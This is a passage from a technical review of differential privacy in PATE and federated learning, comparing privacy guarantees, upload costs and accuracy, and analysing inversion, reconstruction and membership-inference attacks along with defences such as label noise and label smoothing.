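The improvement is large, but the privacy guarantee is missing. Dodwadmath and Stich acknowledge in their appendix that averaging correlates the teachers, so PATE's theorem doesn't directly apply, but they calculate ε as if it did. They find the extra privacy loss hard to quantify because the averaging and correction "do not directly act on private data", yet both use weights and gradients derived from private data. By the worst-case reasoning for FREDY, one record could change all ten votes, and the privacy loss per label would be up to 20γ instead of 2γ.

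Even the ε values they do calculate are too high to be useful, and for the results in the table ε is far above 20. The lowest they report is 11.75, for 100 labels at γ = 0.1. At that setting the corrected teachers' student reached only 21% with fully sorted data, because ten teachers cast too few votes to outweigh noise of scale 10.

Two other methods help clients with dissimilar data while keeping the privacy guarantee. AE-DPFL with domain adaptation makes the clients' models more alike by training each on the same public images, which keeps the teachers independent. Because the clients then agreed more, Zhu and colleagues could raise the noise from σ = 25 to σ = 30. CaPC lets a client ask other parties for labels in the classes it knows least. In an experiment that removed 80% of the horses, ships and trucks from the CIFAR-10 training data, these labels raised accuracy averaged over the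 ten classes by almost ten points, though with a weak guarantee of ε = 20.

*Little is Enough* proposes FedCT, in which the clients label the public images, the server sends back the majority's labels, and the clients add these to their own training data and vote again. Each client's data can influence the others' later votes, as in FREDY. In the private version, however, every client randomises its labels before sending them. Whatever the others learn from them is then post-processing, so a client's privacy loss grows only with the number of times it sends labels. When the clients' classes hardly overlap, the server keeps a label only if more than a simple majority supports it.

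FedCT sets the amount of noise by estimating how many of a client's labels can change if one of its records changes. The estimate assumes that the learning algorithm is stable on average over random data, and it holds only with high probability. Ordinary differential privacy requires a limit that holds for every dataset. FedCT's guarantee is weaker because an unusual record could change more labels than the noise hides.

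### What each client has to send

Votes take much less data to upload than weights. The table shows how many numbers one client would upload if every method used a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million weights for a ten-class task.

| Method | What the client uploads | Numbers uploaded |
|---|---|---|
| DP-FedAvg, 50 rounds | An update in every round | 560 million |
| FREDY | Weights in nine rounds, then votes | 101 million |
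| FedKT, two students | Two models, once | 22 million |
| AE-DPFL, 500 labels | Ten noisy numbers per label | 5,000 |

The figures leave out the traffic that the cryptography adds, which would increase the last row by the largest percentage. *Little is Enough* measured a similar saving on pictures of clothing, where labels for 10,000 public images took 12.2 kilobytes per round and the weights of a small network took 2.6 megabytes, about 214 times as much. The clients also have to receive the public images unless they already have them.

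### Gradient-based methods since 2025

Zhu and colleagues compared AE-DPFL with the gradient methods of 2020 and identified two problems with those methods. First, the methods limit the length of each update. If two clients propose changes of +3 and −1 to a weight, the average is +1, but with a limit of 1 the updates become +1 and −1, which cancel out. Second, the noise grows with the number of weights. A vote avoids both problems because its length is always 1 and it has one entry per class. Zhu and colleagues concede that in the worst case their method also gets worse as models grow, but votes benefit when the clients agree.

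Researchers are still working on both problems. *An Adaptive Gradient Clipping and Noise Injection Mechanism* (2026) replaces the fixed clipping limit with a new one for every layer in every round. *Fed-IGTD* (2026) measured how often DP-FedAvg shortened updates on several tabular datasets. The shortening seemed to explain most of the lost accuracy on the larger, more uniform datasets. On Sonar and Ionosphere, the amount of noise relative to the size of the model and dataset also mattered.

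Liu, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *DP-FedPGN*, found that shortening clients' updates and adding noise together leave the model at a sharp minimum, a point where small changes to the weights raise the error steeply. Such models tend to do worse on new data. The paper's method uses the previous round's average update to steer each client towards flatter regions. Unlike the averages in FREDY and in Dodwadmath and Stich's method, this one already contains the privacy noise, so reusing it is post-processing and causes no further privacy loss. The method also makes the clients' updates shorter, so the length limit cuts away less.

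DP-SCAFFOLD, a private version of Dodwadmath and Stich's correction, does not look promising. *DP-FedSOFIM* (2026) compared several client-server methods on CIFAR-10 at the same privacy budget. After 70 rounds, DP-SCAFFOLD reached 45.7% accuracy and plain DP-FedAvg reached 51.9%. The large gains that Dodwadmath and Stich found with unprotected averages may therefore shrink or disappear once noise is added to the averages.

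The best recent gradient results are much higher. *An Adaptive Differentially Private Federated Learning Framework* (2026) reports 81.1% on CIFAR-10 for its proposed method, against 74.2% for the strongest baseline, DP-FedSAM. The gap between 52% and 81% on the same images, in two papers from the same year, is largely due to different set-ups, so neither figure can be fairly compared with FREDY's 75.1%, which has no valid ε anyway. Zhu and colleagues' tables include no CIFAR-10 result for AE-DPFL, so its clear lead over DP-FedAvg in 2020 does not show that it outperforms today's gradient methods.

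Another advantage of gradient methods is that they need no public data and work for clients too small to train a model alone. But *Statistical Limits and Efficient Algorithms for Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2026) found that more examples per client generally improved accuracy, partly because they reduced the effect of client-level noise.

Clients can also vote on training settings, such as the learning rate, before they train with gradients. In *DP-Hype* (2025), each client tries the candidate settings on its own data and votes for its k best, and the server learns only the noisy totals. The noise grows with √k but not with the number of candidates, so the clients can compare many settings.

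## What label noise does and does not do against inversion attacks

Noise on votes limits how much a label can reveal about one record or one client. An inversion attacker may want something else, such as the face that belongs to a name, and may see more than labels. The released student, the clients' messages, the teachers' outputs and the vote counts each reveal different information, and label noise protects some of them far better than others.

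### What reaches the student

The private data can affect a PATE student only through the labels because, as Abadi and colleagues explain, the student relies on the teachers only through their predictions. Even without noise, the labels carry little information. A hundred labels with ten possible classes carry at most 332 bits, while a single MNIST image takes up 6,272 bits (784 pixels of 8 bits each). The 1,000 labels of the SVHN student carry at most 3,322 bits, while one small colour photograph takes up 24,576. This doesn't rule out reconstruction, because an attacker who already knows what digits look like needs far fewer bits to identify one. Any limit on the attacker's success has to account for that prior knowledge.

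### Reconstructing a single record

Balle and colleagues proved such a limit. Let κ be the chance that the attacker's best guess, made before seeing the model, is close enough to the hidden record to count as a successful reconstruction. If the training satisfies differential privacy with δ = 0, the chance after seeing the model is at most

κ · e^ε

If a blind guess at a whole image succeeds one time in a million, ε = 2.04 allows at most about 8 successes in a million, and ε = 8.19 allows at most about 3,600, or 0.36%. The same ε of 8.19 could raise a 1% suspicion that someone's record is in the data to 97%. The factor e^ε is the same in both cases, but the attacker who wants a whole image starts with a much lower chance of being right.

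Those two values of ε depend on the teachers' votes and come with a δ above zero, so the calculation is only a rough one. A second version of the theorem uses Rényi costs and avoids both problems. For the Laplace votes of the 2016 students, the Rényi cost of T labels at order α is at most 2Tγ²α, whatever the votes. With ρ = 2Tγ², the attacker's chance of success is at most

exp( −(√ln(1/κ) − √ρ)² )

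as long as ρ is below ln(1/κ). At γ = 0.05, ρ is 0.5 for the 100 labels of the MNIST student and 5 for the 1,000 labels of the SVHN student.

| Chance of success without the model | Limit with the MNIST student | Limit with the SVHN student |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.5% | 86% |
| 1 in a million | 0.012% | 11% |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in a billion | 0.011% |

These limits hold even if the attacker knows every other private record and all the noisy labels. The limits are strong for the MNIST student, but for the SVHN student they depend heavily on how hard the record was to guess in the first place.

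Choosing κ is the difficult step in practice. It may be tiny for a photograph, but it is at least 50% for a yes-or-no field in a medical record, and ε = 2.04 (ignoring δ) then lets the attacker's confidence rise to 88%. Balle and colleagues also proved the converse, that an algorithm must satisfy differential privacy if it prevents exact reconstruction even when the attacker has narrowed the record down to two candidates. A weak guarantee is therefore enough only when the attacker knows little about the record beforehand.

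*Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning* takes a different approach and limits the attacker's average error. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning* (2022) considers an attack whose reconstructions are right on average, though each one may be off. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the Rényi cost at order 2 is r, the mean squared error per pixel is at least

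0.25 / (e^r − 1)

For the MNIST student, r is at most 1, so the error is at least about 0.145, which corresponds to a typical pixel error of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the SVHN student, r can be as high as 10, and the minimum error falls to about 0.00001, which allows an almost perfect copy. The minimum doesn't apply to an attacker who always answers with an average-looking digit. Such an attacker may have a smaller error but learns nothing from the model.

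Researchers are still refining these limits. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (2023) covers the most common private training method, and *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026) moves from pixel errors to the features that matter for privacy. This change makes sense because a face shifted by a few pixels has a large pixel error but is still recognisable.

In experiments, much less noise than the theory requires was enough to stop reconstruction. Balle and colleagues trained MNIST classifiers with noisy gradients and found that even the small amount of noise at a large ε stopped their attack, with a negligible loss of accuracy. At small ε the attack still produced realistic digits, but they were the wrong ones, so a realistic image does not show that an attack worked.

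The attack also failed on models trained without noise when the attacker didn't know their random starting weights, even after the attacker had trained on five million examples. Someone attacking a PATE student would usually not know the starting weights of any of the 250 teachers. An attacker therefore looks very unlikely to reconstruct a single private record from a PATE student, although these experiments involved other kinds of model.

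### The look of a whole class

Differential privacy doesn't hide what a whole class looks like, because the student has to learn that to be useful.

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *The Secret Revealer*, developed an inversion attack that recovers this kind of knowledge by searching the outputs of an image generator. They trained the generator on public photographs of faces, none of them of people in the classifier's training data. They tested the attack on three recognisers trained on 30,000 photographs of 1,000 people. A separate face recogniser identified the target in 28% to 46% of the reconstructions, compared with 0% for the 2015 attack by Fredrikson and colleagues.

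The two more accurate recognisers were also the easier ones to invert, and Zhang and colleagues have a theorem to explain it. An attacker who knows the model f and a label y can estimate which images x belong to the label by Bayes' rule:

p_f(x | y) ∝ p_f(y | x) · p(x)

Here p_f(y | x) is the model's own prediction and p(x) is the attacker's knowledge of what images look like in general, which the generator supplies. The better the model uses an image's sensitive features to predict the label, the closer this estimate comes to the true distribution of those features, and the better the attack works.

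Zhang and colleagues then attacked digit classifiers trained with DP-SGD at δ = 10⁻⁵. Even at ε = 0.1, the attack did better than a baseline that filled in missing parts of the image from public data alone. Strengthening the guarantee from ε = 1 to ε = 0.1 made the attack more successful, perhaps because a model that can't rely on individual examples learns more of what is typical. *GAMIN* (2019), an attack that only queries the model, had a similar result. On one measure of success, it averaged 0.96 across the ten digits against a differentially private classifier and 1.0 against an ordinary one.

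Both experiments are good evidence that class features survive strong record-level privacy, but not that private faces do, because a class of digits does not correspond to one person. Zhang and colleagues had trouble training useful face recognisers with differential privacy, so they turned to digits. Their difficulty fits the theory. Each person had about 30 photographs, so a record-level ε of 0.1 becomes an ε of at most 3 for all of a person's photographs together, and noise that strong hides much of what distinguishes one face from another.

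Inversion attacks on face verification systems may not depend on the training data at all. These systems turn a photograph into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compare it with a stored one. *DiffMI* (2025) describes an attacker who obtains a person's embedding and searches for a face that matches it, and argues that a system good enough to recognise people in different poses and lighting must also be invertible. The person need never have been in the training data, so no amount of noise on the labels or during training protects them.

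Nobody seems to have published an inversion attack on a PATE student. By the reasoning of Zhang and colleagues, such an attack should work about as well as on any other model of the same accuracy, and the 2018 MNIST student is 98.5% accurate. But the recovered images would resemble the public examples that the teachers assigned to the class, because the student trained only on public images. If the class were a disease, the attacker would get an image like a typical public scan, with a label from teachers trained on private patients' data.

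The noise on the votes hardly affects inversion attacks. It changes only a few labels, and if it changed enough to blur the images recovered for a class, the student would no longer be worth releasing. In most uses of PATE the recovered images are harmless because the student's training images were already public, but they can be harmful when a class consists of one person.

### When each class is one person

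Suppose a company wants a model that recognises 1,000 people from 30 photographs of each, and trains 250 teachers. One of the people is Anna.

If the company gives all of a person's photographs to the same teacher, each teacher is trained on four people. When the teachers label a public photograph of Anna, her teacher votes for her. The other 249 were not trained on her photographs, and each votes for whichever of its own four people looks most like her. No class gets more than one vote, so with Gaussian noise of σ = 40 Anna wins about 0.1% of the time, no better than a random draw from 1,000 names. The threshold check with the MNIST settings (T = 200, σ₁ = 150) would withhold about 91% of the labels, and the rest would be nearly random.

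The noise protects Anna by preventing this student model from learning to recognise her, which is what the company built it to do. An attacker who inverts the class "Anna" therefore recovers nothing of hers.

Now suppose that Anna is a celebrity with thousands of photographs in the data, and that the company distributes them at random among the 250 teachers. A record-level guarantee can still hold. Every teacher learns her face, so all 250 vote for her and the label is almost always right. The student then learns to associate her face with her name, and an attacker who knows the name can try to recover the face.

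The guarantee still holds because deleting any one photograph changes at most one vote. Deleting all of them could change all 250 votes, which raises the worst-case ε for a label with γ = 0.05 from 0.1 to 25, and that gives no protection. The data-dependent accounting makes this worse because it adds least to the reported ε when the teachers are unanimous, and those are the labels that expose Anna most.

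The student can learn Anna's face only from public photographs of her, so the labels reveal the link between her face and her name. That link is trivial for a celebrity but would matter for someone who appears unnamed in the background of other people's pictures.

Most people fall between these cases. If the company distributes an ordinary person's 30 photographs at random among the 250 teachers, about 28 teachers get at least one. Even if all 28 recognised the person, which is optimistic after a single photograph, the right name would win the vote less than 1% of the time when noise of σ = 40 is added to each of the 1,000 counts. With this many classes, a person becomes learnable, and therefore invertible, only when a large share of the teachers hold their pictures. The record-level ε is then a very poor measure of that person's privacy.

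The same applies to federations. If every client is one person's phone, as in many uses of client-level privacy, each person has only one vote, which isn't enough to make their face the winning label. If the clients are hospitals, a patient treated at several of them has records with several teachers, and a guarantee for single records doesn't cover all of that patient's records together.

### Membership inference on students

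Part of PATE's appeal is the intuition that a student can't leak data it never saw. In *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested this intuition without PATE's noise or voting. They trained one teacher on sensitive data, used its prediction scores to label a separate set of examples, and trained a student on the labeled examples. Then they tried to tell from the student whether a given record had been in the teacher's data.

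The attack repeats the whole training process many times, sometimes with the record in question and sometimes without it, and checks which group of students the real student resembles more. On average the student leaked less than the teacher, but many records were almost as exposed by the student as by the teacher. For 5% of the records, the attack's success rate fell by less than 8 percentage points on CIFAR-10, less than 5 on a dataset of purchases and less than 4 on Texas hospital records.

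In one example, the teacher's data included a photograph of a red parrot, labelled "bird". From predictions on ten other images, only two of them birds, the attack could determine with 73% accuracy whether the parrot had been in the training data. Most of the informative images showed other things with similar red colours. Training on the parrot shifted the teacher's predictions for these images slightly towards "bird".

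Hints like these are mostly in the scores, and PATE passes on only the winning class. If a red car's score for "bird" rises slightly, its label is still "car". Discarding the scores isn't enough by itself, though. When Jagielski and colleagues sharpened the teacher's scores so that most of the weight fell on one class, the attack still found about a quarter as many members at a false-positive rate of 0.1% as it did with heavily smoothed scores.

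PATE adds two more obstacles, which Jagielski and colleagues left to future work. The parrot is in the data of only one of 250 teachers, and noise covers that teacher's vote. *Auditing Private Prediction* (Chadha, Jagielski and colleagues, 2024) measured how much protection remains against an attacker who does everything possible to defeat it. The attacker adds one record to the private data and tries to tell from the labels whether it was there. The audit used 200 or 250 teachers on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing pictures. Each label reveals so little that the audit needed about 100 million simulated votes per question. These were sampled from estimates of how the teachers vote, which avoided training new teachers every time.

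An attacker who could submit the same image repeatedly learned a measurable amount about membership, and more if the added record had a false label. An attacker restricted to ordinary images, like those a student would submit, learned a negligible amount from PATE. This result extends to the student, which can't leak more than the labels it learned from. The result is also indirect evidence against reconstruction, since an accurate reconstruction would reveal membership.

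The audit measures only what these particular attacks achieve. Chadha and colleagues tried to design a more damaging record than a mislabelled image and failed, but they think stronger attacks may exist.

Leakage is likely to be somewhat worse in a federation. The same attacks extracted more information from CaPC, the system in which hospitals answer one another's encrypted questions, than from PATE. PATE's developer shuffles the records among the teachers, so an attacker can't predict which teacher gets the added record or what else that teacher will have learned, whereas a hospital always trains on its own patients. Leakage was greatest in PromptPATE, because each teacher there is a language model with a single private example in its prompt, and that example can decide how the teacher votes on every question.

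Jagielski and colleagues also found that near-duplicates between the teacher's and the student's data increase the risk. A PATE developer should therefore remove from the public set any image that also appears in the private set.

### What the clients send

Gradient inversion needs a gradient or an update computed from one. A client in AE-DPFL sends only noisy votes, so the attacker has no gradient or update to match.

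This protection comes from what the clients send, and it would remain if they added no noise. The noise instead hides whether a particular client's data changed the outcome of the vote. A paper that credits label noise with stopping gradient inversion is probably mistaken about the cause.

FL-PATE and FREDY lack this protection because their clients upload updates or weights during training. Anyone who sees these uploads without noise can attempt gradient inversion. In FL-PATE, the noise in the average at least limits what the other members of the group can reconstruct.

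Instead of gradients or votes, clients can send their models' full prediction scores. In FedMD, an early method of this kind, each client trains its own model and shares its scores on public images, and the clients then learn from the average. Although these scores contain no gradients and describe only public images, Takahashi and others showed in 2023 that a malicious server could use them to reconstruct private face images. The server compares a client's scores with those of its own model on the same public images, and trains a network to turn the differences into images of the client's training data.

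An experiment by Balle and colleagues helps explain why this is possible. Instead of the classifier's weights, they gave their attacker only its raw scores on 200 images for MNIST and 500 for CIFAR-10. The attacker's reconstructions of the one training image it did not know were only marginally worse than with the weights. Unlike a server, this attacker knew all the other training records, but the result shows that a few thousand scores can carry enough information to identify a training image.

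A vote discards nearly all of that information, but releasing an unlimited number of votes still isn't safe. Zhou and colleagues list inversion attacks that need only a model's predicted labels, provided the attacker can make enough queries.

### Repeated answers and the vote counts

The vote counts leak if users can submit the same image to the teachers repeatedly. Wang, Schuster and colleagues built an attack that exploits this weakness (*In Differential Privacy, There is Truth*, 2022) and tested it on the votes of the 250 teachers from the original MNIST and SVHN experiments.

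The attacker stayed within the privacy budgets of the 2018 students (ε = 1.97 for MNIST and ε = 4.96 for SVHN). The attack still assigned an average of only 11% of the votes to the wrong class on MNIST and 5% on SVHN.

More noise made the attack more accurate. In the vote of 200, 30 and 20 used in earlier sections, noise with σ = 40 has about a 0.13% chance of lifting the second class above the first, so even thousands of answers contain few traces of the second class. With σ = 100 that chance is 11%, and the answers show clearly how far behind the second class is. Without noise, the attacker would learn only the winner. The noise also lowers the ε of each answer, so a privacy budget may not stop the attacker in time.

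None of this violates the differential privacy guarantee, which limits what the answers reveal about any one training record, because the vote counts mainly describe the image or person in the question. Wang and colleagues showed the harm using an ensemble that predicts income from census data. They removed every column about education, then guessed that a person had a doctorate whenever 75% or fewer of the teachers agreed. Only about 1% of the people in the data have a doctorate, so the teachers had few such records to learn from and often disagreed on them. On a test set with equal numbers of people with and without doctorates, the guess had a precision of 75%.

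An inversion attacker could also use vote counts. The attack by Fredrikson and colleagues needs a confidence score, and the share of teachers who vote for a class is a good substitute. Nobody appears to have combined the two attacks, and doing so would take a very large number of answers, since each small adjustment to the image requires a new query.

A developer could store the answer to each query and return it whenever the query is repeated. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker can get around this by slightly changing the image, and that storage is impossible in systems such as CaPC, where nobody may see the query. A more reliable defence is to let users query only the student, which always gives the same answer to the same query.

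In a thesis with the same title, Wang (2024) also considers attackers who control some of the teachers, which is a realistic concern in a federation, and finds that the attack becomes much stronger as they control more teachers.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing, which papers on inversion discuss as a possible defence, works differently from label noise. In ordinary training, the targets for an image of a 3 are 1 for the 3 and 0 for every other digit. With ten classes and a smoothing factor of 0.1, they become 0.91 for the 3 and 0.01 for each other digit. Developers use smoothing to keep models from becoming overconfident.

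Label smoothing is deterministic, so it provides no differential privacy guarantee and does not hide any individual record. Struppek and others reported in 2024 that a positive smoothing factor made image classifiers easier to invert, while a negative factor made them harder to invert. For an image of a 3 in a ten-digit classifier, a factor of −0.05 sets the target for 3 at 1.045 and the targets for the other digits at −0.005, which pushes the model towards more confident predictions.

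Adding more noise in PATE always strengthens the guarantee, because it lowers the worst-case ε for a given set of labels. But smoothing directly changes what a model learns about a class, which PATE's noise barely affects. A developer whose classes are individual people might reasonably use negative smoothing when training the student, in addition to the noise on the votes. This does not increase ε, because it only changes how the student learns from labels that are already private.
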